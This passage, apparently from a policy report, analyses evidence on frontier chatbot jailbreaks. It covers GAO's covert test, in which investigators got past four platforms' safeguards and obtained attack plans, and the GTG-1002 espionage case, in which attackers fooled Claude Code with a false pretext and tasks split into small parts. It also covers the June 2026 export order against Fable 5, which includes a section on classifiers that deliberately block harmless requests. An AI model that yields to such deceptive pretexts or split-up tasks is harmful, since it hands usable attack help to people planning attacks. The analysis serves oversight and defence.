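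CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. This weakens the case for alarm, because a jailbroken DeepSeek model would have given a hacker less help than a jailbroken American one. CAISI went on to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. With the AI Security Institute, it also found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. That joint assessment did not cover how well Kimi K3's safeguards hold.

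According to Anthropic, CAISI called Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", a much more favourable verdict than it gave the other company's model. CAISI may have applied the same standard to both companies. The other model answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while Fable 5 blocked nearly all known jailbreaks, which justifies different verdicts. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 also supports the favourable one.

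CAISI published percentages for DeepSeek and named the models it compared, but for Fable 5 the public has only Anthropic's summary, which it can't check. This is partly because the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

American models also differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. All four in CAISI's comparison came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose models later withstood FAR.AI's attacks, so the 8% figure doesn't describe American AI in general. If a Chinese model's compliance under common jailbreaks is a national-security concern, the same reasoning applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI broke hundreds of times with mostly public techniques. Running the same attacks on all of these models and publishing the percentage for each would show whether CAISI's standard depends on the safeguards or on the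 country.

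## Evidence from products in use: covert testing and recorded misuse

Unlike AISI, which works with developers, GAO tested four popular chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies, by having investigators pose as ordinary users. The test therefore covered the products as the public used them, with whatever filters and monitoring the companies had chosen to run. Actual misuse by spies and criminals provides a second kind of evidence, though much of what the public knows about these cases comes from the developers.

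### The covert test

GAO dated its report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose the four platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an explosive device causes mass casualties, and the other two to one in which an attack on the electrical grid causes economic harm. GAO calls them platforms A to D in its detailed findings, so the public can't tell which company's product gave which answers. It also withheld the prompts.

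Each of the four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* calls common techniques, and each platform gave them usable attack-planning information in under 12 hours.

GAO then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It judged the plans largely viable, though it changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. Some answers contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers.

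Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that the two platforms in the explosives scenario were "free of hallucinations". This can't be true of everything they wrote, because one of them must have proposed the attack date that, according to IBTimes UK, did not match any scheduled event. FedScoop reports that only two platforms gave exact dates, and ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) identifies them as the two in the explosives scenario. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions, which the commander had confirmed.

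### What one run on each platform can establish

GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform, which leaves open how often such attempts succeed.

Suppose every platform had the same chance *p* of giving a plan to a team like GAO's within 12 hours. If *p* were below about 47%, four successes in four runs would be less than 5% likely (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore good evidence that chatbots of that generation would often give such a team a plan. Each platform had only one run, so for any single platform the same reasoning rules out only chances below 5%. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms.

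GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, too late for GAO to test them, so its findings can't show whether those models' safeguards were adequate.

GAO's 12-hour limit is not directly comparable with the seven hours that AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. AISI was looking for one technique that would work across a heavily defended subject, while GAO wanted a single plan, on subjects that may have had weaker defences.

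GAO's investigators assembled the plans themselves, using the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. The test therefore shows what experienced investigators could do with a chatbot's help, and a novice might do much worse.

GAO's claim about speed has the weakest support. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as writing that plans that "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI. In its short public summary, GAO dropped the "could have" and wrote that the platforms produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The estimate may be right, but GAO had no comparison team working without a chatbot, and it told Anthropic that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope.

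GAO conceded that the information was not new and that much of it was on the internet, but added that the platforms could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Such suggestions would be a different kind of uplift, possibly a more serious one for an attacker who lacks ideas, but GAO didn't measure it either.

### The companies' letters

All four companies replied in writing, and all said that they had improved their products since the test.

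Anthropic's reply was close to the admissions it had published in June. According to CBS News, the company accepts that someone persistent could obtain harmful material from a chatbot by lying about why they want it. It added that it designs safeguards on the assumption that any single one can be defeated. But it said it could not verify GAO's findings, and Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes its request for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Anthropic evidently wanted more detail than it had received, which was reasonable because a company that doesn't know how a bypass worked will have trouble confirming that it has fixed it.

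Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. According to FedScoop, SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that its moderation policies vary by account type and that the paid US accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. This may help explain how the investigators got their answers, but it is a poor defence, because anyone planning an attack inside the United States could buy the same kind of account.

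OpenAI argued that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added. GAO referred the company to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that someone could use in an attack.

OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and said that three of them, less than 1%, fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop. Walsh described a similar conversation with a company he didn't name. Its representatives said that about a third of more than 300 prompts had received benign answers, a third refusals, and the rest something less harmful than the investigators had asked for. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" he said, but added that the investigators had still got what they were after.

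Two explanations could reconcile the count with the outcome. The three bad responses may have contained the information that mattered, which would mean a model can answer acceptably 99% of the time and still fail at the one task it was supposed to refuse. Or the investigators may have built much of the plan from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable. That would be harder to fix, because refusing more of the plainly harmful requests would not stop someone from combining harmless answers. GAO withheld the exchanges, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

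OpenAI also sent the requests behind the 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. The report includes no outside verification of this result. Even if the result is accurate, it covers only requests that the investigators had aimed at an older model. Against Astra, they would presumably have adapted after each refusal, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke defences that had withstood fixed attacks. OpenAI's replay is evidence that Astra blocks GAO's particular approach, but much weaker evidence that a new covert test would fail.

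### What officials made of it

According to FedScoop, Walsh concluded that the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies behind them. The companies say nearly the same thing when they write that nobody can make a model fully jailbreak-proof. Walsh made no recommendation and called what to do next "almost a society or a civilization question".

Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator from New Hampshire who had requested the audit, said in her statement on the report that a terrorist can log on to an AI platform and leave within 12 hours with "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. That goes further than GAO's conclusion, because it leaves out the investigators' own experience and the outside sources they used. Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI risks.

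Hassan set out her plans in an interview, NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). She wants Congress to do three things:

- bar companies from releasing a new model until it is clear that its safeguards would prevent the kind of exploitation GAO carried out
- hold companies to a high standard for reporting people who attempt such manipulation to law enforcement
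- work out what defences the country's critical infrastructure needs, possibly including defensive AI

The first proposal depends on the meaning of "prevent". If a safeguard has to stop every such attempt, then by the developers' own account no frontier model could be released. If it only has to withstand a test like GAO's, the law would have to specify how skilled the testers are, how long they get and which subjects they try, and a model that passed could still fail a week later against a more patient attacker.

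The proposed condition on new releases would also leave older models in use. Hassan raised this problem when companies said that their newer models have better safeguards, answering that "the older models are still out there".

Her reporting proposal fits GAO's evidence better. The platforms' reactions, such as suspending an account and deleting answers, came too late to keep the information from the investigators. But a physical attack takes time to prepare even after the plan is written, so a warning that reaches the police a day later could still prevent it, if the company can tell a plotter from a novelist or an auditor. Homeland Security News Wire similarly describes the chatbots' safeguards as a weak first lock, and says that how much the weakness matters depends on the defences behind it, most of which are unfinished.

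### A government finding beside a company's admission

A developer's general admission establishes that its safeguards can probably be bypassed. The covert test established that particular people had bypassed the safeguards on four named products at a particular time and obtained information that experts considered usable. An official who wants to act can now cite that result instead of a general statement about AI.

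GAO also had no product to sell or defend. Each company has reasons to describe its safeguards favourably, and the June dispute gave Anthropic a reason to stress that every other company has the same weakness. But GAO has its own incentives, since a senator who favours legislation requested the work and a frightening result attracts attention. Walsh told Cybernews about "rigorous internal debate" over whether to publish, which suggests that the agency took the risks of publicity seriously.

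In some respects the companies' disclosures are more useful than GAO's. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 card which model AISI had broken, in which field and roughly how fast. GAO anonymised its results, so readers can't connect any failure to a company, and nobody outside can repeat the test without the prompts. GAO had a good reason to withhold the prompts, since publishing them would have shown others the method. But outsiders therefore have to trust GAO's account of the exchanges, much as they have to trust a company's account of its own tests.

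All four platforms failed and GAO did not rank them, so the finding supports rules for the whole industry much better than action against one company. The statement that no model is fully jailbreak-proof has the same limit. The finding adds evidence that ordinary products had the weakness in practice and that the companies' monitoring did not stop the investigators in time.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

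Real attackers have got past safeguards too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for spying. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

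According to Anthropic, the attackers deceived Claude by claiming to be doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm and by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Glukhov and colleagues had described the weakness to divided tasks in theory two years earlier. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

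Anthropic's monitoring detected suspicious activity by the group in mid-September 2025. The company spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. By then some of the break-ins had succeeded. The case supports Anthropic's claim that monitoring can cut an attack short, but it also shows that defence in depth can fail for long enough to let attackers break in.

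How much Claude helped the attackers is less clear. They mostly used security tools that anyone can download, so Claude probably contributed speed and labour more than new methods. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as a secret discovery. A state-backed group could presumably have attacked some of these targets without Claude, though perhaps not 30 of them with so few people.

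Nearly all of this account depends on Anthropic's word. The company had the conversation records, and its report named no victims and gave no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could have checked. The story makes Claude look powerful and the company watchful, but Anthropic also had to admit that foreign spies had bypassed an American product's safeguards. That admission was against its interests, which makes the central claim that a bypass occurred credible. The 80–90% estimate deserves more caution, because it flatters the product and depends on how Anthropic counted the work.

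Congress soon treated the report as evidence. The House homeland security committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing on 17 December 2025, and Logan Graham, who leads the company's red team, appeared for it. In its letter, the committee said the case showed what a well-resourced state-backed group could do with commercial American AI even when the provider had strong safeguards, so it was asking mainly about a foreign adversary. A year later, Hassan used GAO's findings to ask whether companies should be allowed to release such products at all.

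### Other recorded cases

Misuse of a chatbot doesn't always involve a jailbreak. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI found people linked to Chinese government entities had tried to use ChatGPT for large-scale monitoring, for example to analyse data gathered from social media. Companies routinely analyse social media data for ordinary reasons, and if a request looks legitimate, even a perfectly jailbreak-proof model might help with it.

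Several cases from 2026 raise the same difficulty. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published two days after the results of GAO's covert test, describes two of them. In February an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack that relied on stolen passwords. In June investigators found that attackers had assigned several AI agents to make malicious software harder to detect. ABC News also mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings, and users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with Anthropic's AI. Anthropic itself disclosed the Yemen case in September.

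| Case | Who says so | Harm reported | Is a bypass reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | Break-ins at a small number of about 30 targets | Yes |
| Stolen-password attack, February 2026 | Industry reports, summarised by GAO | Several devices compromised | Not mentioned |
| Tests of malicious software, June 2026 | Industry reports, summarised by GAO | None stated | Not mentioned |
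| Missile building in Yemen, disclosed September 2026 | Anthropic | None, as the attempt failed | Not mentioned |
| Shootings in Florida and Canada | Authorities, cited by ABC News | Mass shootings | Not mentioned |

Public authorities support the account of the shootings, the gravest harm in the table, but it includes no mention of a jailbreak and no indication of how much the AI contributed. The evidence for the clearest jailbreak, in the GTG-1002 case, comes only from the developer. So none of these cases gives outsiders independent evidence of the whole chain from jailbreak to real uplift to harm. Complete chains like this may well exist but go unnoticed, because police rarely have reason to record how someone phrased a prompt, and a developer may never learn what a user did with an answer.

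GAO took the two hacking cases from industry reporting and did not investigate them itself, so unlike the covert test, they are not government findings. Counting the original report and GAO's summary as two sources would exaggerate the evidence.

The February case offers some evidence of uplift, since a low-skilled attacker launched a widespread attack. But the compromised devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so the attack needed little skill. The attacker's use of several AI services is perhaps more worrying. Each company could see only its own part of the operation, and a request that would look suspicious beside the others may look innocent alone. OpenAI warned in its Astra card that users can spread a harmful task across sessions and accounts. A task spread across companies would be even harder to notice unless the companies compared what they saw.

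Better evidence may come from investigators who don't depend on the developers. MeriTalk reports that GAO has accepted a request from Representative August Pfluger to study how AI has changed the work of law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies work with technology companies to disrupt malicious use. The House has also passed Pfluger's bill to require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year the threat from terrorist groups that use generative AI. When MeriTalk reported on the request, the Senate had not voted on the bill, and GAO could not begin the study until staff finished other work.

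## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon reported it to the US administration. Less than a day later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut down both models for every customer worldwide on 12 June 2026. No attack had been publicly recorded before the order.

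### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, 9 June. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and only the second claims that the government gave its approval.

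Amazon's researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon took the finding to Anthropic first. On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon told administration officials about the bypass. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

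Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also raised the matter with the White House. Officials there encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but stressed that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models. The order that followed covered only Anthropic's models.

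Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

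The letter required Anthropic to get a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic wrote that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody.

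On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on 1 July.

### The reasons officials gave

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Reporters who saw the letter described it slightly differently. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited a risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the regulation that Lutnick invoked requires such a risk and the letter could assert one without supporting facts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter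 didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

| Statement | Reason given, as reported | Mentions the bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter, 12 June | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Not in the reported passages |
| David Sacks, presidential adviser, 13 June | Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Yes |
| Unnamed senior official, mid-June | Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding | Yes |
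| Lutnick's letter, 26 June | "Significant progress" on risks, so trusted partners may have Mythos 5 | Not in the reported passages |
| Lutnick's letter, 30 June | New evaluation of diversion risk, and Anthropic's commitments | Not in the reported passages |
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export-control bureau, July | The government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model | He would not confirm or deny Jassy's call |

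None of these statements, as reported, cites Anthropic's admission that its safeguards could be bypassed. Sacks did use another of the company's positions against it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. That position concerns what the model can do, not how well its safeguards work.

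Officials may have had the admission in mind without mentioning it, but the timing suggests that it wasn't decisive. Anthropic published it on 9 June, and the known pressure on the company began only after Amazon's report. On 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls and let Fable 5 return, Anthropic was still saying that full robustness is probably impossible and that people would find jailbreaks.

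Kessler gave the fullest official explanation to a House committee. He attributed the order to the government's own assessment of how risky it would be for the model to spread. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's testing centre.

That answer is hard to reconcile with what else is known about CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, both the launch version and the version changed in June, and found them extraordinarily strong. Transformer described CAISI as peripheral to the decision. Kessler could still be right, since CAISI may have formed its view after the order, and even strong safeguards may not be enough for a sufficiently dangerous model. No assessment has been published, so outsiders can't tell whether one supported the order.

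Two other reported reasons have weaker support. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor cited one person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak, which is not quite a denial that the group had gained access. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) says that reviewers at the National Security Agency shared Amazon's concerns, but gives no source for this.

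Six days after the order, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had evaluated all of them against the same standard. Answers to those questions would settle much of the argument between Anthropic and the government.

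### Was the order about the model or the company?

Several officials complained less about the bypass than about Anthropic's reaction to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source familiar with the calls, who says that the company brushed off the initial concerns, and a source close to Anthropic, who says that officials gave no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

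These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Everyone agrees that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and that it did not do so until the letter came. Sacks says that Amodei declined to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5, but he presented this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside the government. Anthropic could have refused to withdraw the model without refusing to fix the bypass. It could not have trained and tested a new classifier within 90 minutes, so its choice that afternoon was whether to withdraw the model while it investigated.

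Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export order. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

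If the order was partly a punishment for Anthropic's attitude, it is weaker evidence of how dangerous officials thought the bypass was. Anthropic's willingness to respond is still a legitimate concern. Its safety case relies on a layered defence that includes detecting jailbreaks and closing them quickly, so it has to do this when someone reports a problem. If officials gave no details on the first call, Anthropic had some excuse for hesitating. The excuse is weaker if, as ITPro reports, Amazon had already shared its findings with Anthropic. By that evening Anthropic had also reviewed the report that it believed was behind the order.

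### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two provisions. One, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

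As the law firm Mayer Brown describes them, neither provision sets a standard for safeguards or distinguishes narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. An admission that jailbreaks exist could therefore matter only indirectly, by making diversion seem more likely. The firm thinks the reported offensive capabilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, because the regulation is tied to specific countries.

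It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights. The Commerce Department's export bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

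Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce could cite the risk of distillation in reply. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this. But the same regulations treat a program's machine-readable form more leniently than its source code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the machine-readable form.

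Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not rule on whether the order was lawful.

### Testing Anthropic's defence

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its 30 June post disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which its 12 June statement had left out. Anthropic may not have had all the evidence when it made the first statement, but an official who had seen the exploit code would have been less reassured by the description "minor".

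Anthropic's best evidence is its comparison with other models. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tested on the single exploit, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Outside experts took a similar view. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter saying Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good at these tasks". The signatories could judge other models from their own work, even if they had not seen Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen the report and concluded that the responses were the kind of help defenders need from any AI model. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, so her opinion is useful but not fully independent.

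All this shows that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker little or no uplift, but not that the technique could never give any. The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were easy enough for weaker models, so the demonstration could not have revealed a skill that only Mythos has.

A better test would apply the same technique to problems on which the models differ. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 88.4% of the Firefox trials described earlier, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 scored about 9% on such problems with Amazon's technique, the technique would be as limited as Anthropic says. A score near 88% would support the government's position. Anthropic says in its post that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but reports no test of this kind.

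The government's opposite claim has even less public support. According to Fox Business, administration officials said that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, and Sacks said that it let people operate a cyberweapon. Neither account includes a result that others could check, and Kahn writes that the bypass, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most potent capabilities. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position, though the company hasn't shown what the technique does on hard targets.

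Anthropic also pointed out that it had disclosed the limits of its safeguards at launch. Disclosing those limits doesn't make a model safer. It would answer an accusation that Anthropic misled the public, but no official is reported to have made one.

The company's last argument was that frontier releases would halt across the industry if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That would justify treating Fable 5 differently if the bypass reached Mythos-level abilities, but not if it reached only what eight other models can do. Both sides' arguments therefore depend on the result of a test that neither has published.

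### The best case for the order

The best case for the order combines points officials made separately with one they are not known to have made. It starts with the models' hacking ability. Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks AISI uses to test this, according to Kahn, and Anthropic said Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model.

The warning also came from a credible source. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing, so it stood to lose from a recall. Amazon also sells its own models, which makes its motives less clear, but a complaint from a rival that had not invested in Anthropic would have deserved more suspicion. Officials had to decide quickly, and attackers would keep any working exploit they obtained before a decision.

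Foreign access is the third part of the case. Tom's Hardware notes that unauthorised outsiders had already reached the restricted Mythos model in April, using information from a data breach. Concern about such access explains the order's inclusion of Mythos 5 better than the jailbreak does. Mythos 5 already lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards, and only trusted partners could use it, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards gave officials no new reason to restrict it. A fear that the underlying model was reaching the wrong people would apply to both models.

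An official could then cite Anthropic's own forecast that a universal jailbreak was probably impossible to prevent. AISI had made progress towards one before launch, and somebody had found a smaller bypass within three days. The official could argue that this suggested a much worse one was coming.

How strongly a smaller bypass suggests that a universal jailbreak will follow depends on what the bypass reached. In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will find a universal jailbreak within a month. If a trivial bypass in the first three days is 95% likely when a universal jailbreak will be found that month and 90% likely when it won't, finding one raises the official's estimate only to about 21% (0.19 ÷ 0.91). A bypass that reaches seriously harmful abilities might be 60% likely in the first case and 10% likely in the second, so finding one would raise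 the estimate to 60% (0.12 ÷ 0.20). Anthropic's forecast therefore cannot replace an assessment of the actual bypass.

The order was poorly suited to the danger. It kept the models from British security teams and Anthropic's foreign researchers, but under its terms any American criminal could keep using Fable 5. Rozenshtein warns that controls on foreign employees could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem. Defenders also lost a tool they had started to use. A short suspension for everyone, with a stated test for ending it, would have suited the concern about jailbreaks better. To their credit, officials first asked Anthropic for a voluntary suspension.

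### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. This margin made the dispute harder to resolve. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it only gets answers to these requests, and "narrow harmful" if it elicits a specific harmful behaviour.

Anthropic called the behaviour in Amazon's report a borderline case, unlikely to be dangerous but blocked out of caution. An outsider who sees a model refuse a request and then answer a rephrased version cannot tell whether the original request was dangerous or was blocked only as a precaution. The developer that drew the line between the two also tells the government which side the bypass fell on.

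A wider safety margin also creates more opportunities for jailbreaks. Suppose one company blocks 100 kinds of harmful request, and another blocks the same 100 plus 50 harmless kinds as a precaution. The second company's model can be "jailbroken" in 50 more ways, all trivial. Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any of Anthropic's earlier models, so reports of trivial jailbreaks were likely. An official who counts bypasses without grading their severity would penalise the more cautious company.

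Anthropic could call Mythos dangerous and this bypass minor without contradicting itself. But it had said publicly that only the safeguards made the model fit for public use, so it should have expected officials to take any reported flaw in them seriously, and it needed to offer better evidence than its own description of where the boundary lay. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had argued that same month for letting the government block models that third-party assessors find unacceptably risky. An independent test of the bypass would have been consistent with that proposal, and Anthropic could have asked for one before the letter arrived.

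### The settlement

Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme earlier in the month, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

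Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. DW lists three commitments that he cited, from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters:

- Anthropic will proactively detect and address security risks.
- It will work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It will report malicious activity to the government.

The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change. The reported terms neither require a model that nobody can jailbreak nor set a maximum success rate for attacks.

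For the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too sketchy to help an attacker. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic had set the wide safety margin before launch, so it was not a concession, but the new classifier effectively extends it by blocking more harmless coding and debugging.

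Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's 99% figure is right, she was wrong about the fix, but her second prediction came true, at least at first. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that some users found coding tasks more restricted after the model's return. They also complained that basic biology questions were blocked, which a classifier for hacking requests would not obviously explain.

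It is doubtful that the classifier added much safety. Requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit in Anthropic's own tests. For the cases in Amazon's report, the fix may therefore have changed which model answers without keeping the answer from the user. The classifier protects the public more if the technique would have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 is much better than Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it has seen no sign of that, so its own account implies that the classifier places a considerable burden on users and stops very little.

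Anthropic also published a list of commitments on working with the government:

- **Early access.** Designated officials get expanded access before release to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them, with Anthropic staff to help them test.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and show officials its threat reports before publication.
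- **Joint research.** It will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says the list includes both work it was already doing and new proposals, so outsiders can't tell how much of it resulted from the order. Early access would be the most valuable part if officials use it, because a bypass found before launch doesn't affect customers. But according to Anthropic, the government also tested Fable 5's safeguards before this launch, and nobody in those tests reported the technique that Amazon found within days.

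Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish, on the day they were lifted, which of these changes had satisfied the government. During the talks, an Axios report quoted by Willison, a software developer, said one option was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, but noted that this might not be achievable. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that otherwise it might come down to an "attitude fix". The terms of the letter look closer to an attitude fix. Anthropic had also confidentially filed to go public, which gave it a strong reason to settle, whatever it thought of the government's case.

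### The precedent, and the treatment of GPT-5.6

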